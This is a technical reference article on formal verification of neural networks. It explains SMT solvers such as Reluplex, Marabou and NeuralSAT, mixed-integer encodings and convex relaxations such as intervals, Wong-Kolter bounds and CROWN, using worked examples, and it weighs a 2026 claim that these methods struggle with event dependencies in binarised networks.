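# SMT and convex-relaxation verification of neural networks, and its limits on internal event dependencies

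## What is verified, and what "event dependency" means

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. Testing shows the network's behavior only on the inputs that are run. A verifier is a program that takes a set of inputs, often infinite, and tries either to prove that every input in the set produces an acceptable output or to find one that does not.

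Two families of methods dominate neural network verification. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings has a solution, and they search the network's cases exactly. Convex relaxations replace the network with an over-approximation that is easier to reason about but usually allows some values the real network can never produce. In 2026, researchers at Newcastle University claimed that both families have trouble with the internal behavior of networks that compute with single bits.

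### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to it, very often the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole layer this gives

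v_i = ReLU(W_i v_(i−1) + b_i),

where v_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i the table of weights and b_i the list of biases. The last layer often leaves out the activation and returns its sums as scores, one for each possible answer. Training sets the weights. After that the network is an ordinary mathematical function, if a large one, and this fixed function is what a verifier examines.

A property is a claim of the form "every input in this set gives an output in that set". In a well-known example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks and applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and were exploring the use of 45 small networks that together need less than 3MB. Each network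 takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each of four turns. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

One of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. The input set contains every situation in which

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
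- its bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead,
- its heading differs from that of the aircraft by at least 3.10 radians, so that the two are flying almost directly at each other,
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The output set contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as Katz and colleagues point out, no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the simulated points. The ACAS Xu networks are small by present standards but are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists them in the regular track of the field's annual contest.

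The other standard example is local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image classifier, this means that no change this small to the pixels can alter the label. The property is easy to specify because it doesn't require knowing the correct label for every possible input. But it covers only the inputs near x, so proving robustness at a thousand photographs doesn't prove it at another.

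In practice, verifiers work on the negation of the property. They check whether any input in the set produces an output outside the permitted set, and if none does, the property holds. The competition's specifications follow this pattern, so "unsatisfiable" means the property has been verified. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal basis to the current version of the standard language for such queries. A solver that receives a query in this language either reports that it is unsatisfiable or returns input values that satisfy it. Version 1.0 could refer only to a network's inputs and outputs, but version 2.0 can also place conditions on hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, which matters for any claim about what verifiers can check inside a network.

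### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Neither is much use alone, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proven" is complete.

SMT solvers for networks aim to be both sound and complete. A convex relaxation on its own normally gives up completeness. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, gives the reason for over-approximating methods in general: the computed bounds enclose all the true values, so a property that holds for the bounds holds for the network, but bounds that are too loose can leave a true property unproven, and the verifier then has to return "don't know". The VNN-COMP scoring rules show that the field considers a wrong verdict much worse than no verdict. A correct verdict earns 10 points, no verdict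 earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

Soundness also depends on the arithmetic the verifier assumes. Many verification algorithms use exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run networks. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may no longer be one if the details of execution change. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that the implementation is therefore not guaranteed to be sound.

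### Networks made of integers and bits

Rounding is a different kind of problem in quantised networks, which are designed to use low-precision integers or fixed-point numbers, often of 8 bits, for their weights and activations. In the extreme case, a binarised neural network (BNN), every weight and activation is +1 or −1. Its activation function, Sign, returns +1 for a pre-activation of 0 or more and −1 otherwise.

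Binarized networks are attractive because their arithmetic is simple. If we write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, the product of two values is +1 exactly when their bits match, which is the logical operation XNOR. We can then compute a weighted sum without multiplication by counting matches, an operation hardware designers call popcount. *DBNN* (2026), a circuit design for classifying the spikes of nerve cells, has a layer in which each neuron receives 256 bits. If p of them match the neuron's weights, the weighted sum is 2p − 256. With Sign as the activation and no bias, the neuron returns +1 when at least 128 bits match.

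Replacing 32-bit numbers with single bits can cut memory use by a factor of up to 32, according to the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), which also reports measured gains of up to 19 times in speed and 8 times in memory. BNNs have run on a low-power processor attached to an Arduino board. They also suit FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure, because XNOR gates replace the multipliers. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) notes, however, that the chip still has to add up all the XNOR results. Proposed uses include recognizing activities on wearable devices, detecting irregular heartbeats and finding the drivable part of a road.

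Binarisation reduces accuracy, and many conventional embedded processors have no native support for 1-bit or 2-bit arithmetic. The three traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough idea of the loss. Two keep some real-valued parameters (2,368 out of about 1.8 million in the larger one) and reach 96.45% and 95.28% accuracy on German signs. The third has about a million parameters, all binary, and reaches 81.54%, but it also reads smaller images, so binarisation may not account for the whole gap. People use the name "BNN" even for networks that are only mostly binary, like the first two. The strict definition, in which all weights and activations are ±1, is the one that matters for the Newcastle claim.

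### The claim

In *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (February 2026), Tarraf, Chan, Yakovlev and Shafik propose describing a binary neural network (BNN) as a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places as discrete steps occur. One reason they give is that SMT-based reasoning and convex relaxation "generally struggle to capture the fine-grained event dependencies in the BNN's computation".

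The sentence cites Reluplex for SMT and a 2018 paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter for convex relaxation. Both works deal with ReLU networks rather than BNNs, so the citations identify the methods but give no evidence that they fail on binarised networks. The paper's own experiments compare a Petri net with an ordinary implementation of the same small BNN over 100 rounds of training, check the net for faults such as deadlock, and measure and estimate how large such nets become. None of them runs an SMT-based or convex-relaxation verifier on a BNN. The claim may still be right, but the paper asserts it without evidence.

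The same four researchers made the point more carefully nine months later. *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) describes the Petri net as complementary to existing verifiers and accepts that dedicated BNN verifiers are better for checking input-output properties at scale. It cites methods designed for BNNs and no longer includes convex relaxation in its argument. Its objection is now that verifiers using SMT or SAT (the purely Boolean version of the problem) show whether a property holds but not how the computation reaches its result. It also claims that constraint-based verifiers "cannot express" where the computations of two trained BNNs diverge, which is a much stronger statement than the earlier paper's "struggle".

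### Three senses of "event dependency"

Tarraf and colleagues never define the phrase. In the surrounding text they mention causal dependencies, concurrency and ordering, and events that "directly influence or determine" other events. A method could handle one of these well and another badly, so this reference distinguishes three senses, a division that appears in neither Newcastle paper. In all three, an event is one discrete step of the computation, such as a neuron's threshold giving −1.

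Value dependency means that the values of events constrain each other. Two binary neurons have four possible combinations of values, but the weights may allow only three of them, whatever the input. Two neurons with identical weights always agree. A value dependency is a fact about all permitted inputs together. It doesn't involve time, and it has no direction, because if the first value restricts the second, the second also restricts the first.

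Order means that one event must happen before another. For example, a neuron cannot apply Sign until its sum is ready. Two neurons in the same layer need not wait for each other, so a device may compute them in either order or at the same time. This freedom is called "concurrency". Tarraf and colleagues check several facts about order in their model, such as that the prediction comes before the loss (the measure of error used in training) and the loss before the weight updates. They call this "causal sequencing", but the check establishes only the order of events.

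Cause means that one event made the difference to another in a particular run. The usual test is to suppose that the event had gone the other way, with the rest left as it was, and ask whether the result would have changed. Take an output neuron that simply follows the majority of three hidden neurons. If they vote two to one, each neuron on the winning side made the difference. If all three vote +1, no single one did, because the other two would have carried the result without it. Yet all three came before the output in time, and the output neuron used all three. (Something must have caused the unanimous result, of course, and a fuller definition would have to consider groups of neurons as well as single ones.)

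So order does not establish cause. Value dependency does not either, since the two neurons with identical weights always agree, but only because they respond to the same input, and neither acts on the other. The Newcastle claim therefore has no single truth value until someone says which dependency it refers to.

The phrase "the BNN's computation" is also ambiguous, because the February paper models both training and inference, the step in which a trained network turns an input into a prediction. SMT and convex-relaxation verifiers ordinarily take a network with fixed weights, and nobody offers them as a way to trace weight updates. A fair comparison therefore covers only inference in a fixed, trained BNN, which is also the setting Chan and colleagues chose for the later paper.

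### Two small networks

Two networks small enough to work through by hand make the differences concrete. The first, the ReLU pair, has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that do exactly the same thing:

a1 = ReLU(x), a2 = ReLU(x), y = a1 − a2.

The output y is always 0. The property to prove is that y is at most 1/4, which is true with room to spare.

The second is the XOR network, a BNN that Chan and colleagues use as their worked example. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Neuron 1 has input weights (−1, +1), neuron 2 has (+1, −1), and both output weights are −1. In symbols,

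s1 = −x1 + x2, s2 = x1 − x2, h1 = Sign(s1), h2 = Sign(s2), z = −h1 − h2, y = Sign(z),

where s1 and s2 are the pre-activations of the hidden neurons, h1 and h2 their activations, and z the pre-activation of the output neuron. With only four possible inputs, the whole behaviour of the network fits into one table.

| x1 | x2 | s1 | h1 | s2 | h2 | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
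| −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The output is +1 exactly when the two inputs differ, which is the logical function "exclusive or" that gives the network its name. The convention Sign(0) = +1 is essential because every row contains a sum of 0. With Sign(0) = −1, the same weights would give the opposite output for all four inputs.

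## How SMT solvers decide a network property

An SMT solver for networks receives the network and the negated property as one formula, so any solution it finds is a counterexample. Most of the formula is linear arithmetic, which computers handle well, but the activation functions are hard to handle.

### From network to formula

The formula has two variables for each neuron, s for its pre-activation and a for its activation. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the input set and the negated property are usually linear inequalities. ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear pieces, so one either-or choice describes it exactly:

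(s ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (s > 0 and a = s).

A neuron is inactive in the first case and active in the second. For the ReLU pair and the property y ≤ 1/4, the formula is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, s1 = x, s2 = x, y = a1 − a2, y > 1/4,

together with one either-or choice for each of the two neurons.

If we fix a case for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and we can use linear programming to check whether they have a solution. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 10^90 combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. A good solver can still rule out most combinations without trying them.

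The formula can also contain more than one network. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of a network, with inputs at most δ apart, and checked whether the outputs always stayed close. This tests robustness across the whole input space rather than around a single point. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and they managed such proofs only for small networks.

### DPLL(T)

Many SMT solvers, including Microsoft's Z3, use an architecture called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed a search procedure for purely Boolean formulas in the early 1960s. The T stands for a theory, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

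The architecture has two parts. A SAT engine works with true-or-false statements such as "neuron 1 is active", and a theory solver works with the linear constraints behind those statements. They run in a loop:

1. The SAT engine picks a neuron whose case is still open and guesses one.
2. It then works out what follows. The formula contains clauses, which are lists of statements at least one of which must be true. If all but one of the statements in a clause are already false, the last one has to be true.
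3. The theory solver checks whether the linear constraints for the current cases have a solution. It may also find that another neuron has only one possible case left, and it passes this back to the engine.
4. If there is a contradiction, the engine traces it back to the guesses responsible, adds a clause that forbids this combination, and undoes guesses as far as necessary.

The loop ends when every neuron has a case and the constraints have a solution, or when a contradiction remains and there are no guesses left to undo. Such a contradiction means the formula is unsatisfiable.

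On the ReLU pair, the engine might first guess that neuron 1 is active. This means x > 0, so the theory solver infers that neuron 2 is also active. Then a1 and a2 both equal x and y is 0, which contradicts y > 1/4. The engine adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive" and undoes its guess. This leaves only x ≤ 0, where both activations and y are 0, which contradicts y > 1/4 again. No cases remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property is proven.

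Two neurons have four combinations of cases, but the solver checked only two. The constraints s1 = x and s2 = x rule out the combinations in which one neuron is active and the other inactive. This is a value dependency between two hidden neurons, and the solver derived it without help from the user.

Learned clauses matter more in longer searches. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with five variables. Suppose the engine's third guess makes neuron 5 inactive and its sixth makes neuron 1 active. The clauses imply the following:

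- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2, and if neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active.

This is a contradiction, and the fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to it. The engine adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active" and jumps straight back to the third guess, where the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. The clause remains for the rest of the search, so the engine will never again try neuron 1 active with neuron 5 inactive, whatever it guesses about the other neurons.

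### Reluplex

General-purpose SMT solvers can take such a formula as it stands, but they do badly in practice. Katz and colleagues gave four of them eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Each query tested whether a particular output could reach a particular value, which it always could. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of the queries, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds for the slowest and under 10 seconds for each of the others.

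The name Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a starting value, then corrects values that fall outside their bounds. It can change some variables directly, and the equations determine the rest. If a variable it can change directly is out of bounds, the algorithm moves it inside. If a variable determined by the equations is out of bounds, the algorithm first performs a pivot, which rewrites the equations so that this variable trades places with one that still has room to move within its bounds. If no variable has room to move, the constraints have no solution.

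Reluplex also allows temporary errors in the ReLUs. It treats s and a as separate variables, so a may differ from max(0, s) for a while. Once all variables are within their bounds, the algorithm picks a ReLU where a does not equal max(0, s) and either sets a to max(0, s) or sets s to a. Either repair may push other variables out of bounds, which the algorithm must then fix.

In the paper's small example, the network has one input x, two hidden neurons with s1 = x and s2 = −x, and output y = a1 + a2. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

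1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. The equation for y no longer holds, so it raises a1 to 0.5.
3. Now a1 is 0.5 but s1 is still 0, which violates the ReLU. It raises s1 to 0.5.
4. Since s1 = x, it raises x to 0.5.
5. Since s2 = −x, it lowers s2 to −0.5, which agrees with a2 = 0.

Everything now fits, and Reluplex reports that the query is satisfiable. At no point did it have to guess a case for either neuron.

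Repairs do not always converge, so Reluplex counts them. After five repairs to the same ReLU, it splits, which means it assumes one of the two cases and tries the other if the first leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. Splitting guarantees that the algorithm eventually stops, and delaying it keeps the number of splits down.

Bound tightening further reduces the number of ReLUs the solver must split on. From an equation v = c1·v1 + … + ck·vk, the algorithm can compute a lower bound for v by using the lower bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each variable with a negative one. Swapping these bounds gives an upper bound for v. If the lower bound of a neuron's pre-activation rises above 0, the neuron must be active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine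 whether each of the others was active or inactive.

For the ReLU pair, tightening makes even the single guess unnecessary. The equation for y gives a1 = y + a2. Since y is above 1/4 and a2 is at least 0, a1 is also above 1/4. So neuron 1 is active and x is above 1/4, which makes neuron 2 active as well. Both activations then equal x, so y is 0, which contradicts y being above 1/4. A method that only passes bounds forward from the input cannot use this argument, because it starts from the negated property and works back towards the input.

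Reluplex also has a limited form of conflict analysis. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but comes from the fifth, the algorithm can undo the last three at once. It uses floating-point arithmetic because a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would make each one at least ten times slower. To keep rounding errors small, the program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations from the originals when the error exceeded one millionth.

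### The ACAS Xu experiment

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on them, some on nearly all 45 networks and others on just one. The table shows five of the ten, with times and splits summed over all the networks covered by each row.

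| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | holds | 109.6 hours | 1,522,384 |
| The same property | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| Head-on intruder: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
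| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The head-on property took about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network on average, far fewer than the 10^90 combinations. The property in the first row took 2.7 hours per network. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

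The size of the input set had a large effect on proof time. At one of the five points where Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. With a larger set, more neurons could be either active or inactive, so the solver has more cases to examine.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Some researchers still build on Reluplex, the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a Reluplex-based framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The main successor, Marabou, started as a new implementation of Reluplex, but by 2024 its default procedure was DeepSoI instead (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024).

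Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, whereas DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to bring this total down to 0, using a convex solver and some random choices. Marabou also uses the total to help decide where to split, picking the neuron with the largest effect on it. The surrounding search through cases is still exact, so the solver remains complete for ReLU networks.

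Marabou 2.0 represents each split as a change to a variable's bounds instead of adding new equations. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half. Users can also write constraints by hand for networks that do not fit a standard file format. Researchers did this for Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, to check whether cluster users could get their jobs done earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved that this would not work for most of the job profiles examined, but found some for which it would.

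Marabou did not yet have full clause learning. Duong and colleagues trace this gap to the first solvers for networks. Reluplex and another early tool, Planet, moved the either-or choices out of the SAT engine and into the theory solver. This avoided an explosion of Boolean cases but lost most of the benefit of learned clauses.

Their own solver, NeuralSAT, puts the choices back into the SAT engine and gives the theory solver a faster way to reject them. Before searching, it runs two attack algorithms that look for a counterexample directly. If they fail, it enters the DPLL(T) loop with one Boolean variable for each ReLU. At every step the theory solver does three things:

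- It runs a linear program on the cases fixed so far, leaving out the ReLUs that are still open.
- It computes bounds for the output with an over-approximation of the open ReLUs, and rejects the current cases if these bounds exclude a violation.
- It uses the bounds on the hidden neurons to fix any neuron that can no longer change sign.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the loop on a network with a1 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1), a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = −a1 + a2 − 1. The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, and the property is y ≤ 0. The first over-approximation gives only y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 2 is inactive. The bound drops to y ≤ −1, which rules out a violation in this case, so the solver learns that neuron 2 must be active, meaning x1 + x2 > 1. It follows that x2 is positive and the pre-activation of neuron 1 is at least 0.5. Both neurons are now active, so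 the network reduces to y = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The linear program finds the contradiction, which proves the property after one guess.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search when it seems stuck, after 300 branches or 50 seconds. It discards its guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. On 60 deliberately hard problems, it solved 38 without restarts and 58 with them. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that learns no clauses, solved all 60.

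In the paper's largest network, which had 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause had 16 statements and so ruled out 2^62,448 combinations. That is only one in 65,536 of all the combinations.

NeuralSAT's advantage over the 2021 version of Marabou appears on larger networks. Both tools solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. On image classifiers with tens of thousands of neurons, NeuralSAT solved most of the problems and Marabou could not run. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier built on the same components as NeuralSAT. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list NeuralSAT in second place.

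The over-approximation inside these solvers is a convex relaxation. Marabou 2.0 runs bound propagation at each new point in its search. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN share a library for bound propagation. Modern SMT-based verifiers therefore use convex relaxation to discard cases quickly and exact search to settle the rest, so a criticism of one approach may apply to part of the other.

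### The mixed-integer encoding

A third exact approach leaves the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace each either-or choice with a switch d that is either 0 or 1. If the pre-activation s always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

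a ≥ s, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ s − l·(1 − d).

When d = 1, the first and last constraints force a = s, and a ≥ 0 then rules out negative s. When d = 0, the second and third force a = 0, and a ≥ s then rules out positive s. The switch must therefore match the sign of the pre-activation, except at s = 0, where both settings give a = 0. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron stays in one state over the whole input set and needs no switch.

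Many earlier encodings used a single large constant M in place of both −l and u, which is why people call this a "big-M" encoding. Any M that is large enough gives a correct formula, but the choice affects the solver's speed. The solver first lets d take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and branches only if the result is inconclusive. With larger constants, this first step allows more values that the network cannot produce.

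Suppose s lies between −1 and 10. At s = 0, the true activation is 0, but a fractional switch allows activations up to about 0.91 with separate bounds and up to 5 with M = 10 for both. In the second case, the solver will usually need more branching to exclude the incorrect activations.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much tight bounds help on a classifier for handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. With bounds computed for exactly these changes, the final solving step took 0.08 seconds on average and explored about two nodes of the search tree, compared with 56 seconds and about 650 nodes when the bounds covered all possible images. Computing tight bounds also takes time, so the verifier starts with simple interval arithmetic and runs a linear program only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. This cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 seconds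 to 3.4.

The quality of the encoding may also explain why two results seem to conflict. Katz and colleagues found that Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, timed out on every query that needed case splits. Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a label. They also verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, a large fraction of which needed no switch. The two papers used different networks and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but Tjeng and colleagues say their optimisations alone sped up a naive mixed-integer encoding by several orders of magnitude. Marabou 2.0 now offers mixed-integer solving as an optional mode.

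### What a verdict contains

When a solver finds the formula satisfiable, it also returns an assignment, which gives a value for every variable in the formula. These include the hidden neurons' variables, so the assignment describes a complete run of the network. In the Reluplex example above, it gives the input 0.5, the pre-activations 0.5 and −0.5, the activations 0.5 and 0, and the output 0.5. Marabou merges and removes variables before it starts, but records these changes so that it can report values for the original variables.

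Users can also recover the whole run from the input alone by feeding it through the network. In the 2025 competition, some tools left out a counterexample's output or reported one that differed from what the network computed, so the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, ignored the reported outputs and reran the networks on the inputs.

An assignment is a list of values in no particular order. The order of the solver's steps doesn't show how the network computes either. In the Reluplex example, the solver set the output first and the input fourth, whereas the network starts from the input.

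An unsatisfiable verdict contains no run, because no run in the input set violates the property. For the ReLU pair, the solver reports only that y cannot exceed 1/4. It gives no values for x, a1 or a2, although every input between −1 and 1 produces a run. Some solvers can add a proof of the contradiction, but the proof covers all the inputs together and does not describe any single run. To see a run that satisfies the property, the user has to send a different query, such as one without the condition y > 1/4.

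## How convex relaxations bound a network's output

A convex relaxation avoids the search through cases by bounding the output over a convex set that contains every value the network can produce. This keeps the verifier sound but usually makes it incomplete.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex because it bends at 0, and this bend forces an exact solver to consider two cases. The convex hull of a collection of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. When linear inequalities describe a convex set, a linear program can maximize any weighted sum of the coordinates over it without splitting into cases.

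### Intervals

The simplest relaxation gives each neuron a lower and upper bound. Interval bound propagation passes these bounds forward from the input, using the same rule for weighted sums as Reluplex's bound tightening. A ReLU then turns the bounds l and u on its pre-activation into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the ReLU pair, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so both activations lie between 0 and 1, and y = a1 − a2 lies between −1 and 1. An output of 1 would need a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, so x would have to be both 1 and at most 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that the two neurons share an input. The same problem occurs even where the network is linear. If x lay between 1 and 3, both neurons would be active and y would be x − x = 0, but interval arithmetic would only place y between −2 and 2.

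Intervals require little computation and work surprisingly well for training. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the best methods at the time for training verifiable networks all used intervals, although the resulting networks were much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the relation between a neuron's pre-activation s and its activation a. Suppose s lies between l and u. If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable, meaning that it is always active or always inactive, and a linear equation describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and three inequalities replace the ReLU:

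a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

They describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation that considers only s and a can be tighter. The mixed-integer encoding reduces to the same triangle when the solver lets the switch take fractional values.

The network becomes a linear program, with a triangle for each unstable neuron and an equation for each weighted sum. To check robustness, a verifier minimises the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. If the minimum is positive for every other label, no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer.

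For the ReLU pair, the triangles give a1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ x. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at x = 0, where a1 = 1/2 and a2 = 0. The true value of a2 at x = 0 is also 0. The value a1 = 1/2 is the average of neuron 1's true outputs at x = −1 and x = 1, which the triangle must allow because it is convex. Each triangle allows its own neuron's value, but the network never produces the two values together.

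### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Solving the linear program is slow for a real classifier because it has a variable for every activation, and a robustness check needs a separate program for each image and each wrong label. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found a way to bound each program's result without solving it. Tarraf and colleagues cite this work, published at a conference in 2018, for convex relaxation.

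Every linear program has a dual, a second program with a multiplier for each constraint of the first. If the first program maximises a quantity, any permitted choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the maximum. A poor choice only loosens the bound, so a verifier can set the multipliers by a simple rule instead of optimising them.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle program looks like a network run backwards. To bound a weighted sum of the outputs from above, the calculation starts with the weights of this sum and moves towards the input, multiplying by each layer's weights on the way. At each neuron it adjusts the coefficient it has reached:

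- If the neuron is always active, the coefficient stays the same.
- If the neuron is always inactive, the coefficient becomes 0.
- If the neuron is unstable and the coefficient is positive, the calculation multiplies it by u/(u − l) and adds −l times the result to the bound.
- If the neuron is unstable and the coefficient is negative, the calculation multiplies it by α, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

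Wong and Kolter set each neuron's α to u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best values. One backward pass then gives a valid bound. The same method computes the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, layer by layer.

Their main aim was to train networks that are easy to verify. Because the bound takes so little computation, training can minimise the worst loss over the relaxed set instead of the loss on the original images. One of the resulting classifiers for handwritten digits has a provable error rate below 5.8% on the test images, even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.1.

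### CROWN and DeepPoly

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same kind of backward pass without using the dual. Its method, CROWN, places each activation between two straight lines. According to Baader and colleagues, DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

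For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is a = αs, where α is again between 0 and 1. Keeping only one lower line makes the relaxation looser than the triangle, which has two lower edges, but it allows simple substitution. To find an upper bound for an output, CROWN does the following:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer.
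2. It replaces each activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. It replaces each pre-activation with its weighted sum over the layer before, and adds up the coefficients.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, and then takes the largest value over the input set.

If the input set is a box, the last step needs no solver. The maximum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre plus, for each input, the absolute value of that input's coefficient times half the box's width in that dimension.

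In the ReLU pair, a1 has a positive coefficient and a2 a negative one, so the substitution gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, Wong and Kolter's choice here, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1/2.

This cancellation is the main advantage over intervals. The bounds depend on the input x, so the method uses the fact that both neurons receive the same x. If both were always active, it would compute y = x − x = 0 exactly, because it loses information only at unstable neurons.

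The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs bounds for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It gets them by running the same backward pass from each hidden layer in turn, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Luna, the bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, reduces this work by computing intervals first and running the backward pass only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable. The original CROWN could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

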